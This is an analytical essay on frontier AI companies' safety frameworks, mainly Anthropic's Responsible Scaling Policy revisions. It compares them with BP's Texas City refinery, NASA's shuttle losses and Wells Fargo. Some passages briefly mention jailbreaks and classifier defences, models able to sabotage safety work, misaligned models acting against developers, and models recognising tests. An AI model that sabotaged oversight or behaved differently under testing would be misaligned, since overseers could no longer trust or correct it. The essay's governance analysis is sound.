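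Collman and colleagues compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for mines they cannot yet detect. Most of the frameworks address known dangers to some extent, and a few include plans to learn about new ones, but the researchers found almost nothing about dangers nobody has identified. Anthropic's policy, for example, left out highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. The same policy called for a compelling case that no unevaluated danger posed a substantial risk. It is hard to see how anyone could make that case while setting a danger aside because they did not understand it.

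Collman and colleagues also object to wording that treats test results as facts. They insert "we assess to" before "pose" where Google DeepMind writes about models that "pose risks of severe harm". The correction is important because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

These critics want companies to publish estimates of the total risk they are creating, how often their tests miss something, and how much risk they are willing to accept. They note that NASA often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. They suspect that AI companies avoid doing so because honest figures would discourage investors and make politicians question whether to allow such companies at all. But they admit they can only guess how much of this is due to cynicism and how much to honest mistakes, habit or motivated reasoning.

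Publishing risk estimates might not help much by itself. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe, and a company could publish a small figure with a long technical appendix. It would resemble the economic analyses Meyer and Rowan described, which reassure investors whether or not anyone believes them. Collman and colleagues partly anticipate this problem and suggest that companies could share their estimates with auditors and regulators who have the skill to challenge them and the power to stop dangerous work.

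One change is harder to blame on a lack of knowledge. Anthropic's original policy promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, and a later version dropped that promise. Anthropic may still have made such plans privately. But a company that expects to keep a pause commitment needs enough money to survive the pause, and this was one of the few promises that called for sacrifices in advance.

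### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the documents more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study in which the median company scored 18%. Its researchers graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. On each criterion, a framework got 0% if it did not mention the practice, 50% if it covered the practice moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the first round of scoring and two others checked it for consistency. The researchers then weighted the criteria by importance and averaged the scores within four groups, which counted equally.

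The researchers also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best scores combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The combined scores are probably a little generous, because researchers who pick the highest of twelve grades on each criterion are likely to pick some that were too lenient. Companies with weaker models may also make bolder promises because they are less likely to have to keep them soon. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five.

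The governance scores are the most useful for testing the critics' view. Some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet, but banks and airlines have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. If scientific uncertainty were the main reason for the low scores, the typical framework should do much better on governance than on risk analysis. The median scores are 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

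Both companies that revised their frameworks during the study weakened some of their promises. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside tests of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. By August it had dropped the commitment to outside tests and wrote only that it "may notify" the authorities. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as AI progress at, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Its next version dropped that figure, replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and newly allowed comparisons with rivals' risks to justify a release. Neither company clearly explained these changes.

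The researchers warn that documents alone cannot show what companies do. A company with strong safety practices and cautious lawyers could score lower than a careless one that writes well. A company may also break a promise that earned it a good score. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to sharing test results. The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in this study, but far lower in AI Lab Watch, a rating that also considers what companies do beyond their frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write one of the twelve documents, G42's, which came third.

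### How an empty policy can become a real one

A company that adopts a framework for show may still end up constrained by it. Someone has to run the tests and write the reports, and the people who apply for such jobs often care about the work. Anthropic's policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and release decisions, and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. An employee who wants to delay a launch can then cite a public promise instead of arguing from first principles. Organisational researchers call it "recoupling" when practice comes back into line with a neglected policy.

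Karnofsky thinks outside pressure may lead companies whose leaders do not take AI risk seriously to hire people who do. He adds that this works only if outsiders pay attention to companies' actions as well as the text of their policies. The new staff also need power and protection. In SaferAI's study, four frameworks scored at least 75% for encouraging and protecting people who speak up, while most of the others scored 10% or less. Without protection, respected specialists may make a policy more believable but be unable to enforce it.

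A gap between policy and practice also does not prove that anyone is pretending. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) examined 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. When local managers responded without central coordination, some gaps were deliberate and others arose without anyone intending them. Such gaps could also arise at a fast-growing AI company whose research, security and product teams each interpret the framework for themselves.

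Vague wording can also have innocent causes. Nobody knows which safeguards would control a highly capable model that worked against its developers, so a company may be honest when it promises only to develop them later. The median score for such safeguards was 6%. But Google DeepMind did not need new research to name its own councils. The critics' case is most convincing when a company omits or deletes measures it already knows how to carry out.

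However, critics can too easily fit any evidence to this view, taking a weak framework as a sign that the company does not care and a strong one as a sign of how badly it wants to impress. They need to predict something that they would not expect from a sincere company. It follows from Meyer and Rowan's theory, for example, that organisations that depend on appearances should resist close inspection. The evidence on this is mixed. None of the twelve frameworks guaranteed outside evaluators the freedom to report what they found, but OpenAI has begun to give METR and others inside access to assess its models and safeguards. If these evaluators can publish serious criticism and OpenAI makes expensive changes in response, it will be much harder to argue that its framework is only for show.

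## The view that public goals work better than binding promises

Holden Karnofsky agrees with the critics that no leading AI company is likely to stop for long just because its own policy requires it. He concludes that companies should drop promises to stop and publish safety goals they can reach. They should also report openly on the risks they are taking, and expect embarrassment if they fall short of those goals. This thinking shaped version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

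### What Anthropic changed

The old policy matched each threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3 included filters to stop a model from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them later. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

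Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
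| Models that help expert-backed teams make new weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Extend those protections to more uses and advise governments on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state-level theft |
| Models with enough access and skill to sabotage safety work | Describe their abilities, behaviour and monitoring in public reports | Make a strong argument that they will not do so |
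| Models that automate or dramatically speed up research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and seek outside review | Make a strong argument that not even states or malicious insiders could use them to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic said of the recommendations in the last column that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In its old policy, the company had presented some of them as its own obligations.

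Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals for security, safeguards, model behaviour and government policy. The goals are not commitments, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals just because it had missed them. One example in Anthropic's (2026) announcement is keeping central records of its critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems.

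The other addition was a Risk Report every three to six months, covering released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it thinks industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals would anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals and what it has done to encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must then approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misaligned models, those that act against their developers' intentions, on eight claims. It also lists ways the assessment could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

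Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July without restoring the pause commitment. In April, it added a sentence stating that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover. That sentence remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still the current version in early December. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic began to require public disclosure of every redaction but stopped guaranteeing the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive it.

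### What Karnofsky learned from the old policy

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, so he is partly judging his own work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the main aim was to create a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation finish work it would otherwise put off. He also hoped to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal.

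His best evidence concerns jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. Anthropic's researchers built filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy pressured the company to resist jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon. Getting the rest of the company to use the filters took more work. Engineers had to build them into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people were busy, and they disagreed about what was dangerous.

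The policy gave the departments involved a common goal with the leadership's support. The Responsible Scaling Officer met with them regularly, and when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy.

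This is good evidence that a public goal can change what a company does, though it comes from one insider and there is no comparison company. It is weaker evidence that the change made the public safer. Karnofsky is unsure the result was worth the effort. Habryka replied that someone could still jailbreak basically any model in about ten hours, and that this is a small obstacle for anyone planning a biological attack. He said he had thought about the question for only about five hours.

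The results for information security were mixed. The policy led Anthropic to expand its security work and limit how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal model weights because the files are very large. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected many smaller, duller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably met even without the new limits. In May 2025, Anthropic settled the matter by excluding sophisticated insiders from the standard.

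Preparation went worst for the next thresholds, ASL-4 and ASL-5, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could either gamble on long shots or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

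Meanwhile, everyone knew that declaring a model over one of these thresholds could greatly harm the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but his testimony is valuable evidence for the view that incentives defeat sincere policies, because he is a senior supporter of the policy. It also adds to that view, because in this case the pause commitment itself created the bad incentive. Staff have more reason not to find a danger when finding one would force their company to give up more.

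A company could deal with that pressure by giving the decision to outsiders who would lose nothing from a pause. Anthropic instead removed the automatic consequence. Karnofsky expected this to make honest Risk Reports easier to write.

### Whether the judgements became more honest

An early test came within months, over the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers that threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally grow threefold a year, together they produce 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in two. A company that made 81-fold progress in one year would therefore have doubled its rate.

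In its public August report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this sentence with the firmer public wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

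Opinions differed on how to read the data. According to Zinner (2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's wider study of Anthropic that the company had now crossed it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

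This supports Karnofsky's view. Under the old policy, the same finding would probably have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, giving its leaders a strong reason to wait for better data. But the public report was less candid than the private one, which suggests that some reasons to play down a finding remained even without that requirement. Anthropic also made the admission in a prospectus, and the risk of legal liability for misleading investors may have mattered more than the new policy.

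In July, Anthropic also narrowed the definition of the threshold to exclude cases where AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or fell. There is a good argument for this change, because the threshold is meant to identify progress that speeds up further progress, but Anthropic made it when it was about to reach the threshold.

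### Goals that people can reach

Karnofsky concludes from the three cases that public goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. An ambitious goal goes beyond what the company would do anyway. An achievable one is within reach of the people who do the work, and a robustly beneficial one stays worthwhile if circumstances change. Resistance to jailbreaks proved both ambitious and achievable. Security against state-backed hackers was ambitious but, in his view, nowhere near achievable. He compares this to a five-kilometre race, which he would run faster by trying to beat his personal record than by trying to beat the world record.

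When Anthropic's staff wrote the Roadmap, they asked who would need to help with each goal and whether those people thought it was feasible. They also tried to imagine situations where they would regret choosing that goal.

Karnofsky fears that people who find a rule unreasonable will meet its letter and ignore its purpose. The change log in Anthropic's policy gives a mild example. The company originally required comprehensive tests every three months, but found that this pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months. Unreasonable rules can also take up the time of the people who care most about safety and turn their colleagues against the whole project. Karnofsky therefore wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". But some necessary safeguards may be very painful, and this approach tends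 to put them last.

If a company hasn't committed to pause, Karnofsky expects the penalty for missing a goal to be public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews for the staff involved. In the multitask model, these penalties are a weak incentive for safety work. He accepts that they are weaker than the threat of having to stop training, but he expects clearer and more realistic goals to compensate.

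His evidence cannot settle this, because Anthropic achieved jailbreak resistance while the pause commitment was still in place. He credits the result to a public goal that leaders visibly supported, but people may also have cooperated because they believed the company might otherwise have to hold back a model.

One of the Roadmap's goals has since provided some evidence for this view. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran from April to September. This is what Karnofsky's rule predicts. But Anthropic had a technical approach in mind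 when it set the goal, and it judged the result itself. Because it also chose the goal, finishing early could mean that it chose an easy one.

### The argument from competition

Anthropic justified dropping the pause commitment mainly by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

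A pause temporarily removes the risk from a company's own next model, but it may increase the risk from other companies if they gain customers, researchers and political influence as a result. Whether total risk rises or falls depends on how careful those rivals are, how much they would gain, and how much safer the paused company could make its model in the meantime. Anthropic did not estimate any of these in its policy. Almost any leading company could make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

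Anthropic calls the situation a collective action problem, which suggests that companies would be glad to slow down if they could trust one another. That would usually point towards an agreement. Karnofsky does not think the race is mainly a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, promises between companies will not be enough, and governments will have to make the reluctant ones comply. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, argue that by this logic Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

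In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now thinks the industry must slow down, and he wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

He also describes how a leading company can raise standards. When a researcher joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He believes this "Race to the Top" works best for the company in front, but concedes that being in front also speeds up the field. Any assessment of the competition argument therefore has to include both the harm a careful company prevents and the harm it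 does by staying ahead.

Events in late 2026 suggest that AI companies can bear at least short delays. OpenAI paused some of its research in August. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay in January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

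The rise does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because investors may have been reacting to other things, such as the prospect of a powerful new model. The delay also lasted only six weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought the old policy might require one of years. But Anthropic delayed without a pause commitment, which supports his claim that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. Nobody yet knows whether it would do the same if the delay were long and investors objected.

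### How the escape clause grew

METR foresaw the competition problem when it proposed these policies. In its first post on them in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a company might continue despite unsafe conditions if it believed that other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using this exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

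Anthropic's first policy had a much narrower exception. Williams and Freund recount that it covered only an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless and clearly malicious developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. This applied even if the developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was close. But Anthropic promised that it would then press the American government to act.

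OpenAI's 2025 clause is stricter in one respect, because it applies only once a rival has released a dangerous model. But METR wanted a company to admit that its work had become unsafe, whereas OpenAI has to conclude that the overall risk would hardly change. A public assurance of that kind probably won't alarm a government into acting the way a public admission of danger might.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework replaced strict rules that the company could relax with modest rules that it will tighten under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it promises to delay development as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have the danger under control, it promises to match their safety and to delay development until it can.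 If only one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay development.

This reversal matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which it admits will often be the case. The old clause kept the strict rule in force under such uncertainty, but now the rule does not apply. Karnofsky sees little loss in this. He doubts that invoking the old clause would have caused any public alarm, and thinks other companies would have learned that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient.

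### Objections to the new policy

Anthropic's staff had described the old promise as binding, as Habryka complained. Karnofsky rejects the idea that the company should have kept it until the last possible moment. He argues that the old requirements were distorting the company's work every day, and that dropping them just as it crossed a threshold would have looked far worse. The early change did give outsiders some warning, but Anthropic declared a threshold met less than nine months later, and its leaders already expected to cross such thresholds soon when they made the change. By the test set out earlier, the revision counts as a failure unless the replacement is as protective as the old requirement, and even the revision's supporters do not claim that a Roadmap protects as well as a pause.

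Another objection is that a pause would warn the world more convincingly than any report. A company that gives up revenue because it fears its own product is hard to dismiss as seeking attention. Karnofsky answers that the evidence is usually too ambiguous for this to work. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping someone build a weapon. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects a company that paused in such circumstances to "look deluded and over-alarmist" and to encourage its rivals.

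He adds that a company in the lead can propose a general slowdown more credibly than one that is behind. But he grants that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document. Publishing the document would help, because outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to conditions they have not seen.

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises a good argument that its models are safe and then decides for itself what counts as one. Karnofsky replies that outside review is risky and largely untried. Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair verdict without revealing secrets, and truly independent reviewers are scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. The policy therefore requires outside review only for the most capable models, and only when the public report leaves out important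 information.

Anthropic has gone further than this, with uneven results. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed or redacted their review but had changed none of their conclusions. About two weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about the risk, including its disagreement over the threshold. Readers can learn that a well-informed outsider disagrees with the company, but without the redacted evidence they cannot check who is right.

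### Why two GovAI researchers warmed to the change

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pause commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. They think Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it admits to high risk in a report while defending the release.

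They changed their minds after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep its promise and pause when necessary, which they already thought unlikely. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something in return. They preferred the third because they value honesty about constraints over commitments that a company will not keep.

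They also liked the replacements more than they had expected. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The Risk Reports cover models that the company uses only internally, and no other leading developer gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. The Roadmap contains specific goals that outsiders can track, whereas under the old policy Anthropic had promised to meet ASL-4 without defining it.

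Their support is conditional because they think the result depends on how Anthropic carries out its plans, and they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also proposed promises that Anthropic could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing or spending for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. Neither would require Anthropic to stop while its rivals continued, so the competition argument doesn't justify leaving them out.

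## What accident investigations show about incentives and safety rules

The three views rest largely on theory and on what insiders say about their own employers. Accident investigators can get better evidence because they can read an organisation's emails, budgets and bonus plans. Their reports help show whether safety rules that an organisation sincerely adopted still failed because of the behaviour it rewarded.

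### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower without draining any. Shortly before the explosion the tower held 48 metres of liquid, but a faulty instrument showed less than three. The liquid overflowed, shot out of a stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary offices close to the stack.

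BP had many safety rules. Its management system listed 91 mandatory expectations, and site policy required everyone who wasn't needed to leave the area before a restart. Nobody carried out the review that would have enforced that policy.

BP's Texas City refinery had been short of money for years. Its previous owner, Amoco, cut maintenance spending by 41% between 1992 and 1999. After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut cash costs by 25%. At Texas City, capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by 45% in a year. BP's refining executives ordered another 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, a BP spokesman said the company's own investigation had not found budget decisions to be a critical factor or immediate cause of the explosion.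 But in 2002 an internal BP analysis had clearly linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending.

The bonus plan at Texas City weighted cost measures at 50% and safety at 10%. In 2003 and 2004, its only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. Three workers died at the site in 2004, and executives still raised the site's bonus scores.

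Injury rates mostly reflect slips, falls and other small accidents. Preventing fires, explosions and large leaks is a separate job, which engineers call process safety. In July 2004, managers at Texas City reported their best injury rate ever, and six days before the explosion the refinery's manager told supervisors that 2005 might be their best year yet for safety. But the Baker Panel, which BP set up at the Chemical Safety Board's urging, found that leaks and spills at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). BP executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because injuries were falling.

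The refinery's record of follow-up tasks from process safety reviews comes close to a test of the multitask model. The recorded completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the process safety manager noted that the decline came after this measure was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. Budget pressure may also have contributed, and the 95% figure may have been too high, since maintenance staff could close a job without doing the work. Still, the model predicts such a decline when a company stops paying for one of two competing tasks.

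### Did BP mean its rules?

The refinery's manager probably did care about safety. In late 2004 he hired consultants to find out the "brutal facts" about safety at the site. They surveyed 1,080 employees and reported that the refinery rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. They also thought a lack of resources was undermining the manager's strong commitment to safety. According to the site's business plan, dated eight days before the explosion, the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

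The executives in London are harder to judge. The Baker Panel did not see detailed budget requests and could not say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety. According to CBS News, BP's own inquiry found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk, but BP had obvious reasons to reach that conclusion. Federal safety inspectors found 301 "willful" violations, a legal category that covers plain indifference as well as intentional disregard.

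After three accidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, a BP task force concluded that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, and that they eventually stopped asking. In 2004, the process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery co-wrote an article warning that injury statistics were a poor guide to process safety. People inside BP understood the problem, but their knowledge did not change what the company spent money on.

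Refineries behaved differently under the same corporate pressure. One refinery manager thought the 1999 cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. In 2006, the Baker Panel surveyed staff at BP's five American refineries. Through 2005, the business plans for these refineries had used only injury rates as key indicators of safety. The table shows the share of operators who disagreed with three statements.

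| Refinery | "The culture encourages raising process safety concerns" | "Managers care more about fixing hazards than assigning blame" | "I can challenge refinery management without fear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Carson | 8% | 16% | 21% |
| Whiting | 9% | 25% | 16% |
| Texas City | 23% | 46% | 43% |
| Toledo | 30% | 50% | 52% |

(The statements are shortened.)

BP had acquired the Cherry Point and Carson refineries when it bought another oil company, ARCO, and their healthier safety cultures largely dated from before the purchase. Good habits can evidently survive for years in a company that does little to reward them. But the survey took place after the explosion, which may have changed people's answers, and the panel found that staff at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

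Toledo had the worst results in the table. In 2022 a fire there killed two workers, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that accident with Texas City. The results did come before the fire, but one fire sixteen years later, after a change in ownership, only weakly confirms that they were a warning.

### How NASA came to accept damage

NASA lost two space shuttles after years of warnings, even though it did not pay its engineers a bonus for each launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traces both losses to the normalisation of deviance, in which technical experts kept redefining unexpected damage as normal.

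Rubber rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage to them from hot gas, but after the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eaten 1.3 millimetres into one ring. Following procedure, they looked for a cause, estimated how much worse the damage could get and ran tests. A ring with a 2.4-millimetre cut still held in the laboratory, and there was a second ring behind the first, so the engineers classified the erosion as an acceptable risk and took their reasoning to the formal review before launch. The next flight succeeded, and the engineers now expected to see some erosion.

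NASA judged later surprises by this looser standard. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past a primary ring. That April, a primary ring in a different joint eroded by 4.3 millimetres and failed to seal, and the backup ring began to erode too. NASA formally restricted launches, but a manager then waived the restriction before every flight, as the rules allowed.

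Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules before the Challenger disaster, although she had begun her research expecting to find that they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Each decision was a small step from the one before, and outsiders who might have objected to the whole sequence saw little of it. Vaughan calls this lack of visibility structural secrecy. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, describes it as a lack of communication between the agency's layers of management.

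NASA's 24 successful shuttle flights before the Challenger launch of 28 January 1986 were also less reassuring than they seemed. If each launch had a 2% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would still be about 62% (0.98^24).

The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because the forecast was far colder than on any earlier flight. They could not prove that cold caused the damage, partly because gas had also leaked past a ring on a warm day. NASA managers challenged their data, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. NASA usually insisted on hard numbers, which is sensible in most meetings, but here it helped lead managers to reject a correct warning.

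Not everyone had come to see the damage as normal. Six months earlier, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his superiors in writing that the seals could fail and kill people. Vaughan's theory explains well why so many conscientious people were comfortable with the risk, but it does less to explain why the others had so little power.

### Columbia and the missing independent authority

Seventeen years later NASA repeated the pattern with foam. Pieces of insulation often broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch, although the design required that nothing hit the spacecraft. Foam from one part of the tank came off on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003). Because the shuttles kept returning, managers came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In January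 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's left wing. The shuttle disintegrated on its way home, killing all seven people on board.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that schedule pressure had shaped decisions before and during the flight. NASA had promised to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to that date. Treating foam strikes as a serious danger would have threatened that deadline. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried several times to get photographs of the wing, and managers turned them down. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have demanded proof that it was safe.

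NASA's safety staff should have corrected this, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. They attended the important meetings but said little. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that their silence weakened the "checks and balances" they were supposed to provide. It recommended a separate engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, that would control technical requirements and waivers and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

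The board also spread the blame more widely than the first view of safety frameworks would lead us to expect. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes a passage in which the board included years of tight resources and political compromises among the causes. The board wanted the White House and Congress to accept responsibility for their part. A NASA manager with perfect intentions could still have faced a deadline and a budget that other people had set.

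Shuttles made 22 more flights after the reforms without losing another crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because at the earlier rate of two disasters in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of the same result without them.

### Wells Fargo's rules against cheating

Wells Fargo's case is the clearest example of rewards overriding a written rule, though it was not an industrial accident. The bank's ethics code forbade staff to manipulate sales to meet their targets, and the bank dismissed people who did. But it also set targets that its managers called "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them.

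In 2004, internal investigators at Wells Fargo warned that employees were cheating because they feared losing their jobs, and recommended reducing or dropping the sales targets, but the bank kept them. Between 2011 and 2016, it dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices. An outside review identified as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers might not have authorised, and a broader review in 2017 raised the figure to 3.5 million.

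In April 2017, the bank's independent directors published their own investigation, which they concluded by blaming the sales targets and aggressive management. Managers had treated each case as the fault of a dishonest employee. A company can therefore enforce a rule thousands of times without fixing what makes people break it. An AI company that has repeatedly disciplined staff for skipping safety tests might be making the same mistake.

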